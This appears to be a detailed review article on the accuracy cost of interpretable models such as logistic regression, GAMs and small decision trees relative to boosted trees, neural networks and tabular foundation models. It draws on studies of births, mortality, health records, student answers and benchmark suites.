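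Completeness can be low even when the gap in R² is small. The median life outcome had an R² of 0.03 and the median gain from complex modelling was 0.01, which would make the one-feature regression only roughly two-thirds complete, though the two medians may come from different outcomes. If completeness is low, a better model of the same features would help. But if a model is 95% complete with an R² of 0.05, a perfect algorithm would raise R² only to about 0.053, so the researcher should look for new features.

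Nobody knows the lowest possible error, so researchers use the error of the best model they can fit instead. If that model is also poor, the simple one looks more complete than it is. On the Polish bankruptcy data, where random guessing puts half of the pairs in the wrong order, the EBM was 101% complete relative to CatBoost in 2025. It is about 93% complete relative to the foundation models that have since nearly solved the task.

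A class of models that can fit almost any pattern will also usually score well on completeness, so *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) combines completeness with a measure of how many patterns a theory rules out. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a version of completeness that scores a theory across a distribution of parameter values instead of only at its best fit. The original version is the relevant one for measuring the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model, because an analyst fits a model before using it.

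### Predicting births

Completeness is calculated for a given set of features, so it cannot separate chance from missing features. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict*, describe a contest in the Netherlands that came closer. In it, 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some used a survey with 987 usable training cases, and others used government registers with about four million people in the training set.

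The best survey model had an F1 score of 0.76. A logistic regression on one variable, whether and when people said they intended to have children, scored 0.64, and only 38% of the submitted models beat it. When Sivak and colleagues removed intentions from two of the strong models, their scores fell substantially. The register data had millions more cases but no question about intentions, and the best register model scored only 0.59. Births were less common in the register data, which lowers F1, but the register model also had larger squared errors than the survey model when the researchers tested both on the same people.

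The researchers then estimated how much chance alone would limit predictions. They simulated people whose age, partnership and intentions were fully known, and left the time to conception, pregnancy loss and contraceptive failure to chance. The best possible F1 was between 0.86 and 0.94 for the survey and between 0.88 and 0.96 for the registers, so biological chance accounts for only part of the shortfall. The true maximum is probably lower, because the simulated people never separated or changed their minds.

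On the registers, a logistic regression with a few demographic variables had an F1 of only 0.19. This low score doesn't measure the accuracy cost of interpretability alone, because the regression also had fewer features than the winning boosted trees and predicted a birth only when the probability exceeded 50%. Several teams tuned this threshold to maximise F1. Births occurred in only 15% of cases, so a 50% threshold can miss most of them. If 60% of the births a model predicts are correct but it finds only 11% of all births, its F1 is 0.19, even if it ranks people well by their probability of having a child.

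### Models trained on whole histories

Most of the evidence so far comes from tables in which each person is a row of summary facts. Complex models might gain more from the long sequences of dated events in registers and medical records. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) trained a network called life2vec on the jobs, incomes and diagnoses of millions of Danes. They trained it first to fill in hidden parts of people's histories, then to predict which adults up to the age of 55 would die within four years.

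Life2vec scored 0.413 and logistic regression 0.149 on a corrected Matthews coefficient, a correlation between predicted and actual outcomes that allows for people whose fate is unknown. The two models had different information, because logistic regression received only counts of how often each kind of entry appeared in one year. But an ordinary neural network given the same counts scored 0.340, so it closed about three-quarters of the gap between logistic regression and life2vec without any information about the order of events. The share is similar on a ranking measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, where logistic regression scored 0.735, the ordinary network 0.822 and life2vec 0.845.

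This is good evidence that a linear model can lose a lot of accuracy on data about people, at least with millions of cases. It is weaker evidence against interpretable models in general, because the comparison included no GAM. Sequence models also don't always perform best. In the Dutch contest, a transformer trained on life histories and a fine-tuned language model each scored 0.57, slightly below the boosted trees.

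In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter language model on about 52,000 life histories from a German survey. The model correctly predicted the type of a person's next life event 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for XGBoost and 52.9% for logistic regression. XGBoost and logistic regression used the same hand-made summary features, so the 5.3-point gap between them is the loss of accuracy from using the linear model. The language model's 3.4-point lead over XGBoost may come partly from details that the summaries left out, such as the names of occupations and illnesses.

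Its lead was much larger when the prediction also had to give the right age, at 35.3% against 15.0% for XGBoost and 8.6% for logistic regression. However, the baselines used separate models for the event and the age, so they could not adjust the age to the predicted event. Some retirement ages were also artificial, because the researchers assigned retirement at 67 to anyone without an earlier pension record, a rule that a flexible model can learn exactly.

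Results on health records vary with the task. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) reports public-benchmark AUCs for two conventional models and for CLMBR, a network pretrained on patients' histories.

| Prediction | CLMBR | Boosted trees | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission to intensive care | 0.848 | 0.799 | 0.701 |
| Long hospital stay | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.704 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.810 | 0.741 | 0.751 |
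| New diagnosis of heart attack | 0.729 | 0.725 | 0.678 |
| New diagnosis of pancreatic cancer | 0.813 | 0.824 | 0.856 |
| New diagnosis of coeliac disease | 0.557 | 0.723 | 0.758 |

The pretrained network is clearly better at predicting what happens in hospital, but logistic regression has the higher average AUC on new diagnoses. *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* (2025) also finds that models using counts of medical codes are competitive with CLMBR and language models on eight tasks. Although counts are simple, a model with a weight for each of thousands of codes would still be too large to read.

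Other studies report much larger gains for pretrained networks. In *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025), the largest network predicts bladder cancer with an AUC of 0.911, compared with 0.819 for XGBoost and 0.813 for LightGBM, another implementation of boosted trees. For lung cancer, the AUC is 0.914 for the network, 0.705 for XGBoost and 0.873 for LightGBM. XGBoost and LightGBM work in very similar ways, so a gap of 0.17 between them suggests that at least one had poor settings. The network beats the better of the two by about 0.04 for lung cancer and 0.03 for breast cancer, but by 0.19 for liver cancer.

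*Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2025) shows how much such a lead can depend on the information each model receives. When XGBoost had only patients' diagnosed conditions, it predicted cancer one year ahead less well than two pretrained networks did three years ahead. After the researchers also gave it medications, procedures and demographics, its one-year predictions were about as good as one network's three-year predictions. The other network remained ahead for many cancers, including breast, lung and pancreatic cancer.

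## How does the amount of training data change the cost?

A regression with four variables performed nearly as well as the best models in the Fragile Families Challenge, which supplied about 2,000 training families. Logistic regression performed much worse than neural networks on the records of millions of Danes. The amount of training data may explain part of this difference. Researchers study its effect with learning curves, which plot a model's performance on test cases against the number of rows used to fit it.

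A logistic regression with ten features has eleven numbers to estimate. A few hundred rows can be enough to estimate them fairly well, so its learning curve rises steeply and then flattens. A decision tree that can keep adding branches usually starts lower, because many of the branches it grows from few rows reflect chance, but it continues to improve as more rows support finer distinctions. If the tree can express a real pattern that the regression can't, its curve should eventually cross the regression's. In the least-squares example with 10 and 500 coefficients, the curves cross at the break-even point of 9,800 rows.

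The accuracy cost at any sample size is the black-box model's accuracy minus the interpretable model's. It can be negative in a pilot study and positive on the full dataset.

### Logistic regression against decision trees

In *Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression*, Perlich, Provost and Simonoff (2003) measured learning curves on 36 two-class datasets, the largest with about two million examples. For each dataset they set aside a test set, drew training samples of increasing size from the rest, and fitted every method to the same samples. They repeated this ten times and averaged the curves. They built the trees with C4.5, a standard program at the time, and used both single trees and averages of many trees.

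The curves crossed on 15 datasets. The trees finished ahead on 11 of these, as the theory suggests, and logistic regression finished ahead on the other four. Some crossings came very late. On a dataset of patents, the trees overtook the regression only after 100,000 examples. On a dataset of census records, they became more accurate than the regression at about 10,000 examples but still ranked people less well at nearly 40,000.

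A researcher could therefore make either method look better by choosing the sample size. When Perlich and colleagues used the size that most favoured trees on each dataset, trees were more accurate on 22 datasets and logistic regression on 1, with 13 ties. At the sizes that most favoured logistic regression, it was more accurate on 14 datasets and trees on 8, with 14 ties. This helps to explain why a large comparison by Lim, Loh and Shih in 2000 found logistic regression more accurate on average than C4.5, a tree method. Their training sets averaged about 900 rows, compared with 60,000 at the largest sizes in the 2003 curves.

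Which method was more accurate also depended on how separable the two classes were. The table shows which method was more accurate with the largest training sample, grouped by the best AUC that any method reached.

| Best AUC | Datasets | Trees ahead | No clear difference | Logistic regression ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly perfect for every method | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.85 or higher | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
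| 0.80 or lower | 13 | 2 | 5 | 6 |

(The paper's text counts one more win for trees in the middle group than its results table lists.)

This agrees with the theory that noise favours simple models, but separability is measured by the best AUC, which partly depends on which model wins. If trees find a strong pattern that the regression misses, the best AUC is high and the trees win. If both miss it, the dataset looks noisy. Perlich and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimated separability, because the trees' AUC was still rising at the largest sample size on almost every dataset. They suggest that the two low-AUC datasets where trees won, on patents and bacteria, might have moved into the middle group with more data.

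The study is now mainly of historical interest as a comparison of methods, because it used C4.5's default settings and no boosted trees. It also doesn't compare readable models with black boxes, since an unpruned tree fitted to 100,000 rows is usually far too large to read. It is still relevant in practice because analysts often compare methods on a small sample to save time and then fit the winner to all their data, which can lead them to choose the wrong method.

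### Events per variable in medicine

Medical researchers often measure the amount of data in events per variable. An event is one occurrence of the outcome, such as a death, so a study with 200 deaths and ten predictors has 20 events per variable. A study with 10,000 patients but only 50 deaths, also using ten predictors, has five.

In *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014) used simulations to find out how many events different methods need. They started with three groups of patients, who had head and neck cancer, serious brain injury or minor head injury, and copied the patients to enlarge each group to between 17,000 and 26,000. They then fitted a model to each enlarged group and drew new outcomes at random from the model's predicted probabilities, so that they knew the true relationship. They repeated this with each of five methods, because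 a method has an advantage when its own model generated the outcomes. They then fitted all five methods to samples of increasing size.

The paper calls a method data-hungry if it needs many events per variable before its optimism falls below 0.01. Optimism is the AUC on the training patients minus the AUC on the validation patients. Logistic regression usually needed 14 to 28 events per variable for the two head-injury groups and 55 to 127 for the cancer patients. The optimism of random forests often stayed above 0.01 even with hundreds of events per variable. The paper concludes that neural networks, support vector machines and random forests may need more than ten times as many events as logistic regression.

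That figure is for optimism, which doesn't measure how well a model predicts for new patients. A random forest with deep trees fits its training data almost perfectly at any sample size, so its optimism can stay high even when its validation AUC is good. With the full training half of the cancer data, the random forest had a validation AUC of 0.784 and logistic regression had 0.797 when logistic regression had generated the outcomes. When a neural network had generated them, the forest had 0.810 and logistic regression had 0.802. The forest needed more events than logistic regression before its validation AUC levelled off, which is better evidence than optimism that it requires more data.

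The simulation may even have made the flexible methods look more accurate than they are. It used up to 20 copies of each patient and split them at random into training and validation halves, so nearly all the validation patients also had copies in the training half. On the brain-injury data, the random forest reached an AUC of 0.988 when a random forest had generated the outcomes, far higher than anyone would expect on real patients.

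The number of events needed per variable depends on the method and on the true relationship between the predictors and the outcome, so *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* simulates the planned study and calculates the required sample size separately for each method. Its worked example covers logistic regression with and without penalties, random forests with shallow or deep trees, and boosted trees.

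### When exact order matters as well as size

*When is Deep Learning the Best Approach to Knowledge Tracing?* (Gervet, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) compared methods that tutoring software can use to predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. The best logistic regression used the difficulty of the question and the skills involved, the student's ability, and counts of the student's earlier right and wrong answers. The main neural network, Deep Knowledge Tracing, used the whole sequence of earlier answers. Across nine datasets, the regression had the highest AUC on four and the network on five.

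Gervet and colleagues varied the amount of training data from a Chinese tutoring system with six million answers. Logistic regression did better than a neural network when trained on fewer than about a million answers, and worse when trained on more. Even with all the data, the network's lead was only 0.007 (0.772 against 0.765).

The total number of answers can be a misleading measure of the amount of training data, because a model also has to learn about each question. One algebra dataset has 1.8 million answers, but only four students attempted the typical question, and the network overfitted and predicted worse than the regression. The network predicted better than the regression in an engineering course with only 189,000 answers, where 136 students attempted the typical question.

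The network also had the order of events, which the regression's counts don't record. To test whether order mattered, the researchers trained a separate network for each skill, using the order of a student's answers on that skill but nothing about other skills.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Full network | Separate network for each skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2012 | 0.751 | 0.771 | 0.701 |
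| ASSISTments 2017 | 0.714 | 0.770 | 0.744 |
| Engineering statics | 0.819 | 0.829 | 0.827 |
| Squirrel AI | 0.765 | 0.772 | 0.745 |

The restricted networks still beat the regression on ASSISTments 2017 and the statics course, the two datasets where students come closest to following a fixed sequence. Much of the gap on ASSISTments 2017 came from repeated attempts at the same question. With only first attempts included, the gap fell from 0.056 to 0.016. Very long histories favored the regression. In a dataset of Spanish exercises, where the typical student gave almost 3,000 answers, the network stopped improving after about 1,000 answers from a student. The regression, whose counts include every earlier answer, scored 0.863 against the network's 0.832.

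If the network predicts better because it uses the order of the data, an analyst can try giving the regression features that describe that order. Pavlik and Eglington did this in *Automated Search Improves Logistic Knowledge Tracing* with features such as the time since a student last practised a skill and the share of recent answers that were right. A search procedure then chose which features to keep. The resulting regressions beat Deep Knowledge Tracing on all three datasets. On the largest, with 2.5 million answers, a regression with about 100 features had an AUC of 0.788 and one with about 25 had 0.777, compared with 0.773 for the network.

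These smaller regressions are also much easier to read than the one Gervet and colleagues used, which has a weight for every question and therefore more than 100,000 weights on some datasets. However, the result on the largest dataset may be unreliable. The strongest features there were ten levels of question difficulty, and Pavlik and Eglington write that they calculated these from the held-out data. If they meant the test answers, some of the outcomes leaked into the features, which could account for a lead of 0.004 or 0.015.

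### What pretraining changes

The trees, forests and networks in these studies learned each task only from that task's own rows. A tabular foundation model has already learned from millions of other tables, so it can be much more accurate than they are when a new table has few rows.

Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026) sets out the standard mathematical account. Let D be the labelled rows of a new table, x the features of a new case and y its outcome. Let φ be a process that could have generated the table, such as a particular network of causes and effects. The ideal prediction is

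p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ.

This is an average of the predictions from every possible process, weighted by how plausible each process is given the labelled rows. Nobody can calculate the average exactly for realistic tables, but a network trained on artificial tables can approximate it.

Suppose the artificial tables contained only straight-line relationships and sudden thresholds, in equal numbers. A new table has 20 labelled rows, which are three times as likely under the straight line as under the threshold. The straight line then gets a weight of 75% and the threshold 25%. If the line implies a 40% risk for a new patient and the threshold implies 80%, the prediction is 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 80% = 50%. An ordinary decision tree would instead use whichever split best fit those 20 rows.

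Complicated functions get little weight until the data support them, much as in Wilson's polynomial example. An interpretable model may then have little or no advantage in estimation error to offset its disadvantage in approximation error.

The benefit depends on how closely the real table resembles the artificial ones. Neuralk-AI tested several foundation models on a parity task with eight yes-or-no features, and only three solved it. The benefit should also fade as a table grows, because prior knowledge matters less when there are enough rows to determine the answer.

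### Results by size, time and group

*Beyond IID* tests these expectations with BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets that range from 100 rows to a million. Its eleven models include three foundation models, boosted trees, neural networks trained separately on each dataset, and a linear model. In 103 datasets, the test rows are a random sample. In 21, they come from a later period than the training rows, and in 18, they come from groups that don't appear in training, such as a new hospital or country.

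The table shows the top-ranked method for each kind of dataset. The last column gives the share of method pairs with a statistically significant difference in performance, so a low figure means the ranking is uncertain.

| Datasets | Number | Top-ranked method | Pairs that differ significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 training rows | 52 | TabICLv2 (foundation model) | 46% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 38 | TabPFN-2.6 (foundation model) | 61% |
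| 10,000 to 100,000 | 30 | RealMLP (tuned neural network) | 56% |
| More than 100,000 | 22 | RealMLP | 56% |
| Random test rows | 103 | TabICLv2 | 75% |
| Later test rows | 21 | RealMLP | 44% |
| Unseen groups | 18 | RealMLP | 5% |

Compared with the other methods, the foundation models did about as well on tables with a few hundred rows as on tables with tens of thousands, and their relative performance dropped sharply only above 100,000 rows. Large datasets often had other properties that could affect the results, so the researchers used a regression to separate the effects. With other properties held constant, having more than 100,000 rows lowered the best foundation model's rank by 8.0 places out of 28, and testing on unseen groups lowered it by 5.9. Testing on later rows made no significant difference after accounting for size, since 57% of the datasets tested that way were large.

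Groups matter partly because they change how much data a model effectively has. A table with 100,000 patients from ten hospitals is a large sample of patients but a small sample of hospitals. If the aim is to predict for an eleventh hospital, a flexible model can easily learn patterns that don't carry over from the first ten. A random split hides this problem. When the researchers split a grouped dataset called musk at random, almost every model had an error near zero, so an analyst would have concluded that choosing an interpretable model didn't reduce accuracy. When they held out whole groups, the models' errors differed clearly.

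The linear model is the only interpretable one of the eleven, and it did not rank first for any kind of dataset in the table. Over all 142 datasets, its tuned and ensembled version has an Elo rating of 889, against 1,208 for CatBoost and 1,224 for TabPFN-2.6, so it would beat either about one time in seven or eight. Its improvability is 26.3%, against 12.4% for CatBoost, which means its error is very roughly 19% higher than CatBoost's.

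Despite those averages, the linear model came first on about six datasets when its default and tuned versions are also counted, compared with about two for the random forest, which has the higher rating. The linear model also does somewhat better against CatBoost on BeyondArena than on TabArena, where its rating implies that it wins only about one time in twelve. BeyondArena's many tiny tables may be one reason, but the two benchmarks also differ in their tuning and in the kinds of data they include.

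Newer foundation models have narrowed the remaining gaps. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 ranks first overall on BeyondArena. Tuned neural networks still lead on large datasets and on splits that test on later rows or unseen groups, but on tables with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best of them on these time and group splits. Some of the progress on unseen groups may come from Prior Labs giving its model the group labels on some datasets where the original benchmark removed them.

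### Does small data still favour simple models?

With a few hundred rows and a weak signal, a regularised regression is still likely to match or beat a flexible model trained from scratch, such as a neural network or a large tree. But a small dataset is no longer a good reason to expect the regression to beat a foundation model, whose advantage is often greatest when labelled rows are scarce.

On small tables, the average accuracy cost of using an interpretable model instead of a foundation model is probably positive now, but often too small for an analyst with one such table to detect. In Knauer and Rodner's comparison on small datasets, logistic regression usually performed about as well as pretrained networks. Foundation models have improved since then, and BeyondArena ranks them highest for tables of up to 1,000 rows, but fewer than half the pairs of methods differ significantly at that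 size.

With a large amount of data, the remaining accuracy gap is almost entirely the approximation penalty. The network led the regression by 0.007 with six million student answers, which suggests that this penalty can stay small, at least when experts have chosen good features for the regression.

There is much less evidence about GAMs. BeyondArena's eleven models include no EBM or other GAM, and the results Prior Labs added are for foundation models. TabArena includes the EBM, but its smallest dataset has 748 rows and it uses only random splits. Neither benchmark shows how an EBM compares with a foundation model on 200 rows, on data from a later year or on patients from a new hospital.

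An EBM has to learn a whole curve for each feature, so it could well do worse than a linear model on the smallest tables. Researchers could test this by adding an EBM to the BeyondArena benchmark, whose data and code are public. An EBM might have an advantage on unseen groups, because a doctor could look at its curves and remove one that reflects a particular hospital's habits. A benchmark with automatic fitting would miss this advantage, so testing for it would require people to inspect and edit the models before the final evaluation.

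## Which features and relationships keep the cost low?

The approximation penalty depends on whether a readable model can represent the relationship between the features and the outcome. A GAM without pairwise terms can fit almost any curve for a single feature, but it cannot represent interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

### What an additive model leaves out

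Any function of several features splits into an average, one-feature effects, two-feature effects and so on:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

Here f₀ is the average outcome. The effect fᵢ(xᵢ) is the average outcome at a given value of feature i, minus f₀. The effect fᵢⱼ is the average outcome at given values of features i and j, minus f₀, fᵢ and fⱼ. Higher-order terms are defined the same way. If the features are independent, these terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of f. The best additive model then keeps only f₀ and the one-feature effects, so it leaves exactly the variance of the remaining terms unexplained.

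Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent, each is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and y = x₁ + x₂ + 0.5·x₁·x₂. The best additive model is x₁ + x₂.

| x₁ | x₂ | y | Additive model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| −1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.5 | −2 | 0.5 |

The three terms have variances of 1, 1 and 0.25, so the additive model explains 2/2.25 = 88.9% of the variance and loses 11.1%. Adding noise with a variance of 2.25 doubles the total variance to 4.5. A perfect model would then explain 50% and the additive model 44.4%, so the loss falls to 5.6 points. The additive model's completeness is still 88.9%, because the noise halves the percentage of variance that each model explains.

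If y = x₁·x₂, the additive model explains nothing, because the average of y is zero at every value of x₁ and also at every value of x₂. The parity5+5 dataset is a version of this problem with five features.

Interactions often reduce an additive model's accuracy less than these examples suggest. Suppose y is 1 if two independent conditions both hold and 0 otherwise, and each condition holds half the time. An additive model explains two-thirds of the variance, since each condition raises the average outcome on its own. If the task is only to classify cases, the additive model makes no mistakes, because it can give one point for each condition and predict 1 when the total is two. In classification, an additive score only has to put cases on the right side of a threshold, which may be one reason the EBM lost much less on TabArena's two-class tasks than on regression.

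Correlated features can also hide an interaction. If x₁ and x₂ in the first example agree 90% of the time, their product hardly varies, and the additive model loses only 2.4% of the variance. But the correlation may not hold in other populations. In a population where the two features are independent, the same fitted model would have a squared error equal to 18% of the variance.

Some interactions disappear when the analyst changes the scale of the outcome. For example, area and district interact if a house's price is its area times a rate that depends on the district. But the log of the price is the log of the area plus the log of the rate, a sum that a GAM can express exactly.

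### Adding pairs of features

An analyst can also add terms for selected pairs of features, and a reader can view each term as a heat map. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, compared EBMs with and without these terms on six datasets. The benefit varied, as three of the datasets show.

| Task | Metric | EBM without pairs | EBM with pairs | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly bike rentals | RMSE | 99.8 | 49.4 | 40.6 |
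| House prices in California | RMSE | 0.550 | 0.462 | 0.469 |
| Income (the Adult dataset) | AUC | 0.928 | 0.929 | 0.928 |

On the income data, the single-feature curves were enough to match XGBoost without feature pairs. Adding pairs removed the whole gap to XGBoost on house prices and about 90% of the gap in squared error on bike rentals. XGBoost ran with its default settings, so careful tuning might have widened these gaps.

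The bike data contain a strong interaction between the hour and the type of day. On working days, rentals peak when people commute, while on days off they rise to a single broad peak around midday. A model with one curve for the hour has to average the two patterns.

But the pairwise terms make the model much harder to read. By default, the EBM software allows five times as many pairs as there are features. The bike data have 13 features, so the model can include 65 of the 78 possible pairs, and few people would study 65 heat maps. Koike's alternative uses only 15 terms, each a single smooth hill or valley over two features. On bike rentals, it removed about two-thirds of the EBM's gap in squared error, with an RMSE of 66.0. On house prices, its RMSE was 0.589, worse than the EBM without any pairs.

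*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) gives a feature several curves and uses simple conditions to choose between them, which avoids heat maps. In the bike model, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. This method closes 83% of the RMSE gap between a GAM and a model with pairwise terms. Over 24 datasets, it never did worse than a GAM, and it matched or beat an EBM with pairs on more than half. It typically needed only about eight more curves than a GAM. In a test, 25 people answered questions more accurately from these curves than from heat maps. The method uses a black box to find the conditions, so it cannot include an interaction that the black box missed.

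Black boxes can also help to choose the pairs. With 100 features there are 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three, so an analyst needs a good way to search. The standard EBM procedure, called FAST, ranks pairs by how much each would reduce the model's remaining error. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, propose a different procedure:

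1. Fit the foundation model TabPFN to the table.
2. For each row, mask different combinations of features and record how the prediction changes. This shows which groups of two or three features have a joint effect.
3. Count how often each group appears across the rows, and give the most frequent ones to an EBM as extra terms.

Jia and colleagues tested this on 79 small datasets, allowing between one and eight extra terms. They ranked nine ways of choosing the terms, including seven variants of their own method. On regression tasks, their preferred variant had an average rank of 3.5, compared with 4.6 for FAST. They chose that variant partly because it ranked well on these datasets, so the comparison is slightly biased in its favor, but all seven variants had a better average rank than FAST. The choice of terms mattered most when the EBM could include only a few.

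In a separate comparison of six models on regression datasets, an EBM with four of these terms had an average rank of 2.3, ahead of XGBoost at 3.3 and behind TabPFN at 1.6. This suggests that a few well-chosen terms can make a readable model more accurate than boosted trees on small tables, though usually not more accurate than a foundation model. The ranks don't show how large the differences in error were.

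### What trees and neural networks show about columns

Research on why boosted trees beat neural networks also helps explain when interpretable models do well. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared the two on 45 datasets with up to 10,000 training rows. Trees predicted better no matter how long the researchers tuned the networks. The benchmark can't show how often a simple model is enough, because they excluded any dataset where a linear or logistic regression scored within 5% of both a neural network and boosted trees.

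To find out why trees did better, they altered the classification datasets in three ways and measured how the gap changed.

**Irrelevant features.** When the researchers removed the least important half of the features, boosted trees lost little accuracy. Removing these features narrowed the gap between trees and ordinary neural networks, and adding columns of random numbers widened it. A sparse model suits a table whose information is in a minority of its columns, because it ignores the rest. But half of a 50-column table is still 25 features, more than a short rule list can use.

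The researchers rotated the features, replacing the columns with random mixtures of all the columns while keeping the distances between rows the same. A person's age and weight, for example, would become two numbers that each blend both. This loses no information, but the networks then beat the trees, reversing the earlier ranking. An ordinary network can undo the mixing as easily as it can learn from the original columns. A tree splits on one column at a time, so it benefits when each column means something by itself.

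Most interpretable models benefit for the same reason. Suppose the outcome is x₁², where x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1. A GAM can express this exactly with one curve. Now replace the columns with u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2. The outcome becomes

x₁² = u²/2 + v²/2 + u·v.

The first two terms together have a variance of 1, and so does the interaction u·v, so the GAM now explains only half the variance, although the outcome and the information in the table have not changed. A linear regression fitted by least squares would be just as accurate after any rotation, but its weights would apply to mixtures of the original features that nobody can interpret.

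The researchers smoothed the targets by replacing each training label with a weighted average of the labels of similar rows, which blurs sudden changes. The trees became clearly less accurate, while the networks' accuracy hardly changed, so the trees had been using irregular patterns that the networks had failed to learn. An EBM can represent a sudden jump in the effect of one feature, such as a change in risk at a legal age limit, but a straight line or a very smooth curve cannot. However, the smoothing used all the features at once, so it doesn't show whether the irregular patterns belonged to single features or to combinations of features, which a GAM would miss.

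These experiments included no interpretable model, so they are indirect evidence about how much accuracy such a model would lose. The rotation test is the most informative of the three because it changes only whether each column is meaningful on its own.

Neural networks have since overtaken boosted trees on both TabArena and BeyondArena. One likely reason is that newer networks process each column separately before combining them. Grinsztajn and colleagues had already pointed out that this stops a network from treating rotated and original columns alike, and that it seemed to improve accuracy. Meaningful columns still help an interpretable model do well, but they no longer give it an advantage over the best neural networks, which can use them too.

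### When a small tree is enough

In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (2024), Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues study when a small decision tree can approximate a more complicated classifier. The classifier, called the target, can be any fixed yes-or-no rule, and each split in the tree applies one test from a given set of simple tests. They measure how hard the tree is to read by its depth, the largest number of tests that any case goes through.

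Their main example is a target that answers yes for points inside a circle. What a tree can achieve depends on the tests and on where the data lie:

- If the tests can only compare a point's horizontal position with a threshold, no tree can approximate the circle for every distribution of data. Two points can lie one above the other, one inside the circle and one outside, and every test treats them alike.
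- If the tests can use any straight line, some tree reaches any desired accuracy on any distribution. But no limit on depth works for all distributions, because the tree needs more and more lines as the data crowd closer to the circle.
- If there is also an empty ring just outside the circle, a polygon that fits inside the ring separates the two classes perfectly. The depth then has a fixed limit that depends only on the width of the ring.

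If one class lies inside a circle of radius 1 and an empty ring of width 0.1 separates it from the other class, a regular polygon with eight sides is enough to divide them. A ring of width 0.01 takes 23 sides, and one of width 0.001 takes 71. A tree that checks one side at a time needs one level per side, so a wide gap between the classes keeps it shallow enough to read.

Bressan and colleagues prove that only these three cases are possible if the set of tests has limited capacity. This rules out intermediate cases, such as targets where the depth has to grow slowly as the permitted error shrinks. If the permitted error alone is enough to limit the depth, then a single constant limit holds for every distribution and every level of accuracy.

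The proof combines weak trees into a strong one. Suppose that on any distribution, some tree of depth d does better than a coin toss by at least a fixed margin. A result from game theory then implies that some mixture of such trees is right more than half the time on every case. A majority vote of r trees drawn from this mixture, where r is a fixed number, can therefore classify the cases correctly. Placing a copy of the second tree under every leaf of the first, a copy of the third under every leaf of the result, and so on, turns the vote into a single tree of depth at most r × d.

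A fixed depth can still be large. If the vote needed 50 trees of depth three, the combined tree could have a depth of 150. The theorem also proves only that a tree exists, not how much data or computing time is needed to find it. It assumes the target is a fixed rule without noise, so on a noisy task it applies to the best possible classifier rather than to the recorded labels.

In the circle example, the accuracy cost also depends on which columns the model can test. If the analyst adds a column for each point's distance from the centre, a single test on that column reproduces the target exactly, with or without a gap. The boundary is curved only in terms of the original columns. Measures of linear separability, which predicted the accuracy cost across 90 datasets, also depend on the choice of columns.

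### How better features lower the cost

Experts often build interactions into a feature before anyone fits a model. Body mass index divides a person's weight by the square of their height, so a GAM that includes it needs no separate term for the interaction between weight and height. In the example where y = x₁·x₂, adding a column for the product would raise the share of variance that an additive model explains from zero to 100%.

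The features can also account for most of a black box's apparent advantage. In *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*, Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on 216,221 hospital stays at two US medical centres. The networks used each patient's whole record up to the moment of prediction, which averaged more than 200,000 pieces of data by discharge. The researchers compared them with short logistic regressions based on published clinical scores. The regression for deaths in hospital used 28 factors, including heart rate, temperature and common laboratory tests. Google Research publicised the gains over these traditional models in *Deep Learning for Electronic Health Records*, including an AUC of 0.95 against 0.86 for predicting deaths.

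The study's supplement contains a fairer test of the neural networks. *Risk stratification*, Sontag's MIT lecture slides, reproduces the results under the heading "No big wins from deep models on structured data/text". The results include a logistic regression that used all the available features. Tangchitnob (2023) explains in *Journal Club* that the regression's features were sorted into five time intervals, from less than a day ago to more than a year ago. The table gives AUCs for the first hospital and then the second.

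| Prediction | Short clinical model | Logistic regression with all features | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.85, 0.86 | 0.93, 0.91 | 0.95, 0.93 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.70, 0.68 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.77, 0.76 |
| Stay of at least seven days | 0.76, 0.74 | 0.85, 0.83 | 0.86, 0.85 |

Giving logistic regression the full records closed about 70% to 90% of the gap between the clinical models and the networks, depending on the task and hospital. A version that ignored the timing of events scored up to 0.02 lower. The networks' remaining lead was 0.01 or 0.02, so most of their gain over the clinical models came from using more information rather than a more complex function.

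The full logistic regression is too large to read, so this doesn't mean that an interpretable model could have matched the networks. The short clinical models are the only readable ones in the comparison, and they trailed the networks by 0.07 to 0.11. Their features came from earlier clinical scores, and the study had no short model with features selected from the full records. The true accuracy loss for a well-designed short model is therefore probably between the two gaps.

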